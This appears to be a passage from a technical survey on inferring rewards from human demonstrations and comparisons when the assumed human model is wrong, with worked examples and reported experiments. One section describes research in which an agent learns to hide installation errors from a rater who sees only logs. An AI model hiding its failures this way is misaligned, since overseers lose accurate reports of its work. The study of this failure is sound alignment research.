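Instead of modelling people's mistakes, a learner can put a limit on how costly they are. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that each demonstrator $k$ comes with a number $\epsilon_k$, the most that their policy $\pi_k$ could fall short of the best one. The learner keeps every reward $R$ that satisfies

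$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k,$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return under $R$. The rewards that remain are the feasible set.

Suppose a demonstrator always takes the detour. Under the optimality model, the detour must be at least as good as the direct route, which rules out the true reward. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the direct route may be better by up to 0.1, so the true reward stays in the set, along with rewards that favour the detour. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the true reward is out again. (The paper also rescales rewards and returns, which doesn't matter for this example.)

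Adding a demonstrator removes from the set any reward under which that person would fall short by more than their limit, and leaves the rest unchanged. Kim and colleagues also bound how far the policy that is best under the true reward can fall short under any remaining reward. The bound is small if the demonstrators' limits are low and some mixture of them visits nearly the same states and actions as that policy.

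A second guarantee can hold even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. The demonstrators' strengths must vary enough that, under any seriously wrong reward, at least one of them looks worse than their limit allows. The limits must also be nearly exact, because a loose limit rules out very few rewards.

Both guarantees ensure only that the best policy scores well under the remaining rewards, and bad policies may score equally well. For example, a constant reward satisfies every constraint. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward that most separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline, such as random behaviour.

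They tested the method on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew one portal and ignored the rest. Going from one demonstrator to 20 cut the best policy's shortfall under the inferred reward from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum entropy learner, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because the maximum entropy learner had a fixed $\beta$ of 1 and its rewards had to sum to 1, so it couldn't rescale them to make up for a wrong $\beta$.

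In a second test, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. A small language model learned from their demonstrations how to score answers. On average, it scored the correct answer higher than a nearly correct one 70% of the time with the new method and 32% with maximum entropy. A constant score would give 50%.

The main weakness is the reliance on these limits. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them if they are unknown, but a limit that is too low can remove the true reward. The learner still has to assume how much reward people's errors lose, even though it no longer needs a model of how people err.

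### Options the person never considered

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person knew about, even when the person chose well among them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches the eye, and never notices a cheaper, larger bag on the same shelf. A learner that assumes the shopper saw both bags will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

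They sort these errors into five classes, each labelled with a letter and a number. The letter is A if the best option was available to the person and B if the learner wrongly thinks it was. The number is 1 if the learner's list of options is too short, 2 if it is too long, and 3 if the learner's list and the person's overlap but neither contains the other. The table illustrates each class with the three routes. Its last column gives the average return lost to the error, compared with a learner that knew the right options, in 24 simulated gridworld cases per class.

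| Class | Person's options | Learner's list | Person's choice | What the learner concludes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | All three | Direct, detour | Direct | Direct beats detour, but nothing about the third route | 0.04 |
| A2 | Direct, third | All three | Direct | Direct beats both, which is true | −0.04 |
| A3 | Direct, third | Direct, detour | Direct | Direct beats detour, which is true | −0.001 |
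| B2 | Detour, third | All three | Detour | Detour beats both, which is half true | 0.23 |
| B3 | Detour, third | Direct, detour | Detour | Detour beats direct, which is false | 2.06 |

Class A2 is slightly helpful because the learner wrongly assumes the person rejected an option, but that option really is worse. Freedman and colleagues prove that the effects of classes A1 and A2 cancel out on average. If the person would make the same choice from either of two lists, swapping the person's list with the learner's turns a loss into an equal gain. When both arrangements are equally likely, the expected loss is zero. An individual error can still cause a loss, and the proof doesn't cover a designer whose errors all go one way.

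Class B3 is the dangerous one, with a worst-case loss of 24.7. In a gridworld example, the person knows only two poor paths and takes the one that crosses slightly less lava. Every alternative on the learner's list is shorter and crosses less lava, so the learner infers that the person likes lava and long walks, when in fact the person dislikes both. This can happen only if the person's choice is the worst item on the learner's list. A longer list is more likely to include something worse, so Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a list that is too long rather than too short.

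A realistic bias can produce such errors. In another gridworld, the simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, because the word "goal" suggests a path should end there, and so overlooked a path that avoided the lava altogether. The learner assumed the person had rejected that path, and this mistake reduced the return by 0.67.

Comparisons largely avoid this problem because the dataset records both options. The same error could arise only if the rater ignored one of the clips or the dataset paired the wrong ones, though Freedman and colleagues tested only demonstrations. But raters can easily misjudge what happened in the clips.

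### Judging behaviour better than one's own

Comparisons have another advantage when people perform a task badly, because judging a performance takes less skill than giving one. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) uses this in a method called T-REX. Given poor demonstrations ranked from worst to best, T-REX uses the logistic comparison model to fit a reward that gives higher-ranked demonstrations higher returns.

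Suppose a robot runs one metre in the first demonstration, two in the second and three in the third. A learner that assumes near-optimal behaviour looks for a reward under which these runs are about as good as possible. If the learner is instead given a ranking of the runs, it can infer that going further is better, and will then try to run six metres.

In their robot simulations, Brown and colleagues saved demonstrations at regular points while an agent was learning to run, and kept only the worst, as few as nine in some tests. They cut the demonstrations into pieces of 50 steps and labelled each piece by the rank of the demonstration it came from. These labels are often wrong, because a bad demonstration can contain good stretches, but 5,000 pairs of pieces were enough to train the reward. Across the robot and Atari tasks, the resulting agents often scored more than twice as high as the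 best demonstration. The robot rankings came from the true returns, however, so these results show what the method can do with a good ranking, but don't test how well people rank. The method also still worked when the experimenters added noise to the rankings.

A follow-up called D-REX removes the need for the human ranking. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of noise to that policy, and assumes that more noise means worse behaviour.

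Kim and colleagues object that ranking demonstrators doesn't guarantee the right reward. In their counterexample, one demonstrator always takes the first of three actions, which is the best. Two others nearly always take the second action, and a fourth always takes the third. Each of the first three people is ranked above the fourth, but they aren't ranked against one another. If the rewards must sum to 1, the best fit assigns all of the reward to the second action, because the higher-ranked person nearly always takes it in two of the three comparisons. Ranking the first demonstrator against the other two would supply the missing information. But people can't be ranked when they are equally good overall and skilled at different things, as in the portal experiment.

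### When raters don't see everything

Comparisons of finished clips protect the learner from a rater's false beliefs about how the environment works only if the clips show everything that matters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of what happened, fill in the rest from their beliefs, and compare the returns they expect.

In their main example, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The rater sees only a log. The agent can run the installation normally, which records any error in the log, or add a command that hides errors. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. Let $q$ be the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure after seeing such a log.

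Stopping has a return of 1, a visible failure −4, and a hidden failure $-4-r$, where $r$ is a penalty for hiding it. The learner assumes that the rater saw everything, so it gives both stopping and a hidden failure the return that the rater expects on average:

$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\,(-4-r) = 1 - q\,(5+r).$$

With $q = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, this is −2.

| What happened | True return | Inferred return |
|---|---|---|
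| Stopped after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Installed CUDA | 11 | 11 |
| Failed visibly | −4 | −4 |
| Failed and hid it | −5 | −2 |

If the installation works half the time, trying it openly has an expected return of 3.5, and trying it with errors hidden has an expected return of 3. But the inferred return for trying it with errors hidden is 4.5, so training produces an agent that hides its errors, even though the rater considers a hidden failure as likely as not. In general, training has this result whenever $q$ is below $5/(5+r)$, which is 83% here.

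More suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose $q$ is 0.9 and the installation works only 10% of the time. Stopping is best, with a return of 1, while trying openly has an expected return of −2.5. But the learner assigns stopping a value of −4.4, because stopping leaves a log that looks like a cover-up. It therefore trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because an open attempt leaves a clear record.

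Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation, where the agent raises its apparent return by making the rater overestimate that return more. The second is overjustification, where the agent gives up true return to avoid being underestimated. They prove that a policy that is optimal only under the inferred return must show at least one of these failures, compared with a policy that is optimal only under the true return. The proof assumes that what the rater sees is a fixed function of what happens, and that the inferred and true returns have different optimal policies.

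A learner could instead model what the rater sees and believes. In simulations of the two cases above, this fixed the second but not the first. In the first, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was hiding errors, so the learner can infer only the average return of the two kinds of success from the rater's answers. If the rater considers both kinds equally likely, returns of 20 with hiding and 2 without fit the answers as well as 11 for each, and a learner that inferred 20 and 2 would still reward hiding errors. Lang and colleagues prove that when the answers do determine the return, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes an error in the inferred return that is at most proportional to it.

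### When raters disagree

Most comparison datasets pool many people's answers, and the learner fits one reward to all of them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that if people compare every pair equally often, this reward ranks the options by Borda count, a score from voting theory that equals an option's average chance of beating the others.

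Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can either mention or leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to them, while for the other 20% it is worth 10. On average, mentioning the grant is worth $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$. But if everyone states their own preference without error, 80% of the answers are against mentioning it, and a logistic learner with $\beta = 1$ infers a value of about −1.4.

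No algorithm can fix this using the same data. If the grant information were worth only 2 to the low-income students, its average value would be −0.4, and everyone would answer exactly as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version: when raters differ in hidden ways like this, their comparisons can't always identify even the order of the average values. The order is correct if the differences between raters behave like ordinary noise, independent for each option and equally spread. It can be wrong when a few people care much more than the rest about particular options.

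Pooled demonstrations have the same problem. If the same students chose for themselves whether to open a page about the grant, their choices would also split 80 to 20.

The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that the voting rule is harder to see in practice, where comparisons are sparse and the reward model has to generalise across prompts. The effects can still be large. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness data and 25.1% for one trained on both.

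The proposed remedy is to learn a range of possible scores for each response and judge the response by the low end. This cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The improvement came from using the low end, since using the same model's average scores gave a rate of 32.1%, worse than the standard method.

Disagreement can also make the pooled preferences form a cycle. If a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C and two thirds C to A. The fitted reward gives all three the same score, although nobody is indifferent. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that one person's preferences can also form a cycle when they judge different comparisons by different qualities. Instead of fitting a single reward, some researchers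 look for a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time against those of any other policy.

Raheja and Pochhi also report that comparisons of two responses can't identify the different types of rater in a mixed group. For example, if half the raters rank the responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, and B is the natural compromise. If the halves instead rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, every pair still splits evenly, but the compromise is now A. If the data don't record which answers came from the same person, a learner can't distinguish these two groups, however many comparisons it collects. Asking each person to rank all three responses would distinguish them.

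## Tests of both sources on the same task, and ways to combine them

Most of the experiments so far gave the learner either demonstrations or comparisons, so any difference in their results could come from the tasks. Ghosal and colleagues tested both sources on the same task and varied how noisy the learner assumed people to be.

### A noise level set too high or too low

The task was a 10 by 10 grid with tiles in four colours and a goal in one corner. The unknown reward gave each colour a value. The learner started with 1,000 candidate rewards, each a vector of four numbers with length 1, and updated its beliefs after five pieces of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues scored the learner by regret, where 0 means the agent did as well as possible and 1 means it did no better than acting at random.

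Ghosal and colleagues compared three learners. The default learner assumed $\beta = 1$, the oracle used the true value, and the fitted learner estimated $\beta$ from 20 earlier pieces of feedback, given while the simulated person pursued known rewards. For both demonstrations and comparisons, when people were much noisier than $\beta = 1$ implies, the default learner did clearly worse than the fitted one, which nearly matched the oracle. When people were less noisy, the default learner had about the same regret as the others. They therefore recommend guessing low if $\beta$ is unknown.

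With unlimited data from one source, a constant error in $\beta$ only rescales the reward. Here the learner had only five pieces of feedback, and it couldn't rescale the reward because every candidate reward had the same length.

Overestimating $\beta$ is worse than underestimating it because the learner then gives too much weight to the person's slips. Suppose two trajectories truly differ by 0.5 in reward and the person picks the worse one. Under the true reward, this choice has a probability of 38% if the learner assumes $\beta = 1$, but only 0.7% if it assumes $\beta = 10$, so a single slip can nearly rule out the true reward. A correct answer always has a probability of at least 50% under the true reward, so it can never count as heavily against that reward.

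Ghosal and colleagues also state that if the person never errs, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever $\beta$ the learner assumes. This isn't true in general. In the three-state example with $\beta = 10$, the learner's model gives the direct route a probability of 73% if the detour is worth 0.8, its true value, and 99.9% if it is worth 0.2, so a choice of the direct route fits the wrong value better than the true one.

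### Fitting the noise level to biased people

A fitted $\beta$ can also help when people's errors are not random. Ghosal and colleagues simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, who cared too much about the best moment, or who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Even without modeling these biases, the learner with the fitted $\beta$ beat the one with the default $\beta$ for the first two, but not for optimism and pessimism. For demonstrators who were both short-sighted and too focused on the best moment, regret was 0.37 with the default $\beta$, 0.11 with the fitted one and 0.05 for a learner that modeled both biases, with standard errors of about 0.1.

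Part of this benefit comes from not overestimating $\beta$. With short-sighted demonstrators, lowering the default $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 closed much of the gap, and raising it to 5 widened the gap.

The learner estimates $\beta$ on one task and uses it on another, so fitting also requires that the same $\beta$ suits different rewards. For short-sighted people, the best-fitting $\beta$ hardly changed from one reward to another, but it varied more for optimistic people. With extreme biases, all the candidate rewards explained the behaviour about equally well, so no choice of $\beta$ could have identified the right one.

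For comparisons, Ghosal and colleagues simulated only short-sightedness, by discounting the rewards in each trajectory. Even when the learner knew the discount, it recovered the reward from comparisons over a narrower range of discounts than from demonstrations. Within the narrower range, fitting $\beta$ helped substantially.

They also ran a small study in which seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, with the reward shown on the screen. Demonstrating was deliberately hard, because the game ran at six steps per second and the agent kept sliding if the person didn't press a key. Comparing was easy, because there was no time limit and the screen showed how many steps each trajectory spent on each colour. The learner fitted $\beta$ on four of the rewards and then inferred the fifth.

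Fitting $\beta$ worked better than setting $\beta = 1$ for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement was clearest when the learner could choose the type of feedback (p = 0.0001). Each person contributed five trials, so these p-values are too small if the tests treated all 35 trials as independent. The study shows that one person can need a different $\beta$ for each source. The experimenters made demonstrating harder, so the results don't establish that people are generally better at comparing.

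### When a comparison is more informative than a demonstration

Ghosal and colleagues found that whether demonstrations or comparisons are more informative depends on $\beta$, even when $\beta$ is the same for both. Demonstrations were more informative when people were careful. When people were noisy, comparisons were more informative, even though a demonstration is a choice among many more options.

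This example simplifies their explanation. Suppose a person likes one of four compass directions. A long walk in that direction is worth 1 to them, and a long walk in the opposite direction is worth −1. Short walks in those directions are worth 0.2 and −0.2, and walks in the other two directions are worth 0. Each direction has one long walk and four short ones, so a demonstrator has 20 options. The learner starts with 2 bits of uncertainty because the person is equally likely to like any of the four directions. The table shows how many bits a learner that knows $\beta$ gains on average from one demonstration and from the most informative comparison.

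| $\beta$ | One demonstration | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

At $\beta = 1$, the demonstrator takes a short walk 76% of the time, mainly because there are so many short walks. A short walk is weak evidence about what the person likes. With a comparison, an experimenter can leave out the short walks and ask about two long ones. At $\beta = 10$, the demonstrator almost always takes the long walk they like best, so the demonstration shows which one that is, while the answer to a comparison gives at most one bit of information.

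These figures assume that the learner's model is right, so they don't show which source is more robust. At $\beta = 1$, comparing the long walk north with the long walk east gives 0.16 bits, more than a demonstration. But if the learner wrongly assumes $\beta = 10$, its average log loss on the true reward rises from 2 bits to 4.1 after a demonstration and to 4.9 after this comparison. The more informative source raises the loss more here because the learner treats every answer about long walks as almost certainly correct. Comparing north with south raises the loss only to 3.2 bits, so the result also depends on which question the experimenter asks.

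A learner that chooses its own questions uses $\beta$ both to choose each question and to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues tested where having the right $\beta$ matters more. In one simulation, people had a $\beta$ of 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, and the default was 1 for both. The right $\beta$ mattered more for choosing the question, because a learner that asked for comparisons lost little by treating them as less reliable than they were. In another simulation, the default was 10 for both, and the true values were 1 for demonstrations and 0.5 for comparisons. The right $\beta$ mattered more for interpreting the answers, because the default learner still mostly asked for demonstrations, the better choice, but treated them as far more reliable than they were.

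### Newer tests

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. Each dataset had up to 10,000 segments of 50 steps. Without noise, no kind of feedback was best in every environment. Demonstrations did best in a swimming task, and comparisons matched or did worse than other kinds in many tasks.

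They then added noise to the feedback. In two walking tasks, the rewards learned from comparisons tracked the true reward well at first but got much worse as the noise increased. Rewards learned from demonstrations tracked it less well from the start, but the noise affected them less. However, how closely a learned reward tracks the true one is weak evidence of how well an agent will do, because agents sometimes reached near-expert performance with rewards that barely correlated with the true one.

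The test also added noise to the two sources differently. For comparisons, noise flipped answers, mostly between segments with similar returns. For demonstrations, Metz and colleagues added random numbers to the recorded states and actions instead of having the demonstrator act badly. The learner also treated each demonstration as a comparison in which the expert's behaviour was preferred to random behaviour. This comparison is easy to get right even with poor demonstrations, which may be why noise in the demonstrations did less harm.

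In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a wrong noise level more directly. Their learner infers one reward from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops, and models the person separately for each kind of feedback. They made one kind noisier than the learner assumed and measured the return of the resulting policy, scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly optimal. The table shows the results for comparisons and demonstrations in two gridworlds.

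| Feedback used | Noisier than assumed | Cliff grid, before and after | Sparse-reward grid, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | Comparisons | 59 → 47 | 80 → 20 |
| Demonstrations only | Demonstrations | 80 → 15 | 95 → 10 |
| All four kinds | Comparisons | 100 → 90 | 100 → 90 |
| All four kinds | Demonstrations | 100 → 38 | 100 → 50 |

Combining sources protected the learner from bad comparisons much better than from bad demonstrations. Making all four sources noisier did about as much harm as making only the demonstrations noisier. But the learner had 64 comparisons and only one demonstration in these grids, so random errors in the comparisons could average out. Each setting also had only ten runs, with standard errors of up to 17 points, and the two kinds of noise may not have been equally severe. The results show that a combined learner can depend heavily on one source,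 but not that this source is always demonstrations.

Combining demonstrations and comparisons can also help language models. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) trained a reward model on both and tested it on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. The model scored 72.6%, compared to 71.2% for one trained only on comparisons. The gain came from reasoning questions, where the score rose from 69.2% to 76.8%. The experiment shows that demonstrations added useful information, but it didn't vary the human model, so it doesn't show whether the combination is more robust to a wrong one.

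### The two noise levels act as weights

When a learner uses both sources, it assumes a coefficient $\beta_D$ for demonstrations and $\beta_C$ for comparisons. If both are wrong by the same factor, the learner still only rescales the reward. If they are wrong by different factors, the learner can rank options incorrectly, even though either error would be harmless if it used only that source.

Suppose the direct route has a reward of 0.9, the detour 0.8 and the third route 0.5. The detour is closed during the demonstrations, so the person chooses between the direct route and the third route, and the comparisons are only between the detour and the third route. The person has $\beta = 5$ when demonstrating and $\beta = 10$ when comparing, but the learner assumes 10 for both. It infers from the demonstrations that the direct route beats the third by 0.2 instead of 0.4, and correctly infers from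 the comparisons that the detour beats the third by 0.3. It therefore wrongly concludes that the detour is better than the direct route. A learner that assumed $\beta = 1$ for demonstrations and $\beta = 2$ for comparisons would overestimate every gap by a factor of five but rank all three routes correctly, because the ratio between the two values is right.

The coefficients also determine which source the learner follows when the two disagree. Suppose a person takes the direct route in 40 of 100 demonstrations but prefers it to the detour in 65 of 100 comparisons. The table shows how much better than the detour the direct route seems to a learner that uses demonstrations alone, comparisons alone, or both.

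| $\beta_D$ | $\beta_C$ | Demonstrations alone | Comparisons alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | −0.041 | 0.062 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 5 | −0.041 | 0.124 | −0.008 |
| 5 | 10 | −0.081 | 0.062 | 0.032 |

Within each source, changing $\beta$ never changes which route seems better, but it does in the last column. In the second row, the comparisons alone suggest a gap twice as large as in the first row, yet they have less influence on the combined estimate, because the learner now considers them noisier. With two routes, the combined estimate favours the direct route exactly when

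$$\beta_D\, n_D\,\big(p_D - \tfrac12\big) + \beta_C\, n_C\,\big(p_C - \tfrac12\big) > 0,$$

where $n_D$ and $n_C$ are the numbers of choices from each source and $p_D$ and $p_C$ the shares in favour of the direct route. (This is the slope of the log-likelihood at a gap of zero.) The number of choices matters as much as $\beta$. A demonstration with 50 steps counts as 50 choices, which may help explain why a single bad demonstration did so much harm in Baur and colleagues' grids.

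This also shows that fitting $\beta$ can keep a biased source from outweighing a better one, though it doesn't correct the bias. If someone takes the worse route 60% of the time in a calibration task, the best-fitting $\beta_D$ is zero, and the learner ignores their demonstrations.

Baur and colleagues say their method has the advantage of needing no hand-set weights for the different kinds of feedback. It avoids the problem of averaging rewards that differ in scale. On the cliff grid, averaging separately learned rewards gave a return of 55, compared with 100 for joint inference. But the assumed noise levels now determine the weights, which are only as good as those assumptions. Metz and colleagues instead averaged the rewards from all six kinds of feedback, with and without giving more weight to rewards predicted with less uncertainty. Averaging matched the best single kind of feedback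 in one walking task but did no better than the average kind in another.

### When the sources contradict each other

If both human models are right, a second source can only help. Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two sources rules out some rewards that the other leaves open, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either alone. They add that most sources leave similar ambiguities within one environment, so data from several environments may help more than adding a second source.

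If a model of the human is wrong, there may be no reward that fits both sources. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have said it to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. We don't know which, but at least one of the inferences from her words and her behavior is confidently wrong.

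To combine the two sources with Bayes' rule, we multiply their likelihoods, which can produce a conclusion that neither source supports. Suppose Alice's favourite food could also be pasta, and we start by treating all three foods as equally likely. Based on what she says, the probabilities are 98.999% for toast, 0.001% for cake and 1% for pasta. Based on what she eats, the figures for toast and cake are swapped. After multiplying and normalising, we would be 83% sure that she likes pasta best. The calculation would be correct if both models were right, but the conflict is strong evidence that at least one of them is wrong.

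Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose to fall back on a wider range of rewards. Their method, multitask inverse reward design, starts with one inferred reward from each source and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a random mixing proportion.
2. Simulate behaviour in that proportion from an agent that pursues the first reward and one that pursues the second.
3. Infer a single reward from the mixed behaviour with maximum causal entropy.

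If an agent is as noisy as the one assumed in the third step, then pursuing any of the resulting rewards provably does at least as well, by the true reward, as pursuing the worse of the two original rewards. This is a modest guarantee, since picking one of the two sources at random would satisfy it too. The method also keeps whatever the two sources agree on, which is a drawback when both are wrong.

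In their kitchen example, an agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast. One reward strongly favours cake, the other toast, and both slightly favour pasta. An agent that plans with this method and tries to keep its options open makes dough, which suits both cake and toast but rules out pasta. A variant of the method allows for each source being wrong about different foods. Pasta might then be best, so the variant's agent leaves the flour alone. The variant protects against more kinds of error, but its agent gets less done.

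Another option, suggested by Joar Skalse, is to choose the policy whose worst expected return across the sources is highest:

$$\max_\pi \min_i J_i(\pi),$$

where $J_i$ is the expected return under the reward from source $i$. We can try this on another of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' examples, in which an assistant books a flight for Alice. She says she wants the shortest flight, which suggests a penalty of 9 per hour and 1 per dollar. She has usually bought cheap flights, which suggests the reverse. The last two columns show what happens if the learner assumes twice the true $\beta$ for her past choices and so halves that reward.

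| Flight | Reward from what she says | Reward from past choices | Worse of the two | Past choices, halved | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −82 | −9 | −82 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | **−47** | −11.5 | −47 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −56 | −28 | **−28** |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −82 | −41 | −41 |

If the assistant must pick a single flight, it chooses the $2 flight, a sensible compromise. With the wrong $\beta$, it chooses the $6 flight, so the worst-case rule does not remove the problem of weights. Rescaling each source's rewards so that its best flight scores 1 and its worst 0 would lead the assistant to choose the $2 flight in both cases. But a source that indicates almost no difference between the flights would then have as much influence as one that indicates a large difference.

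The worst-case rule also lets a single bad source block a good option. As an alternative, Skalse mentions methods from social choice theory, which would treat each source as a voter. When the assistant has time to wait, it could also ask Alice which flight she wants.
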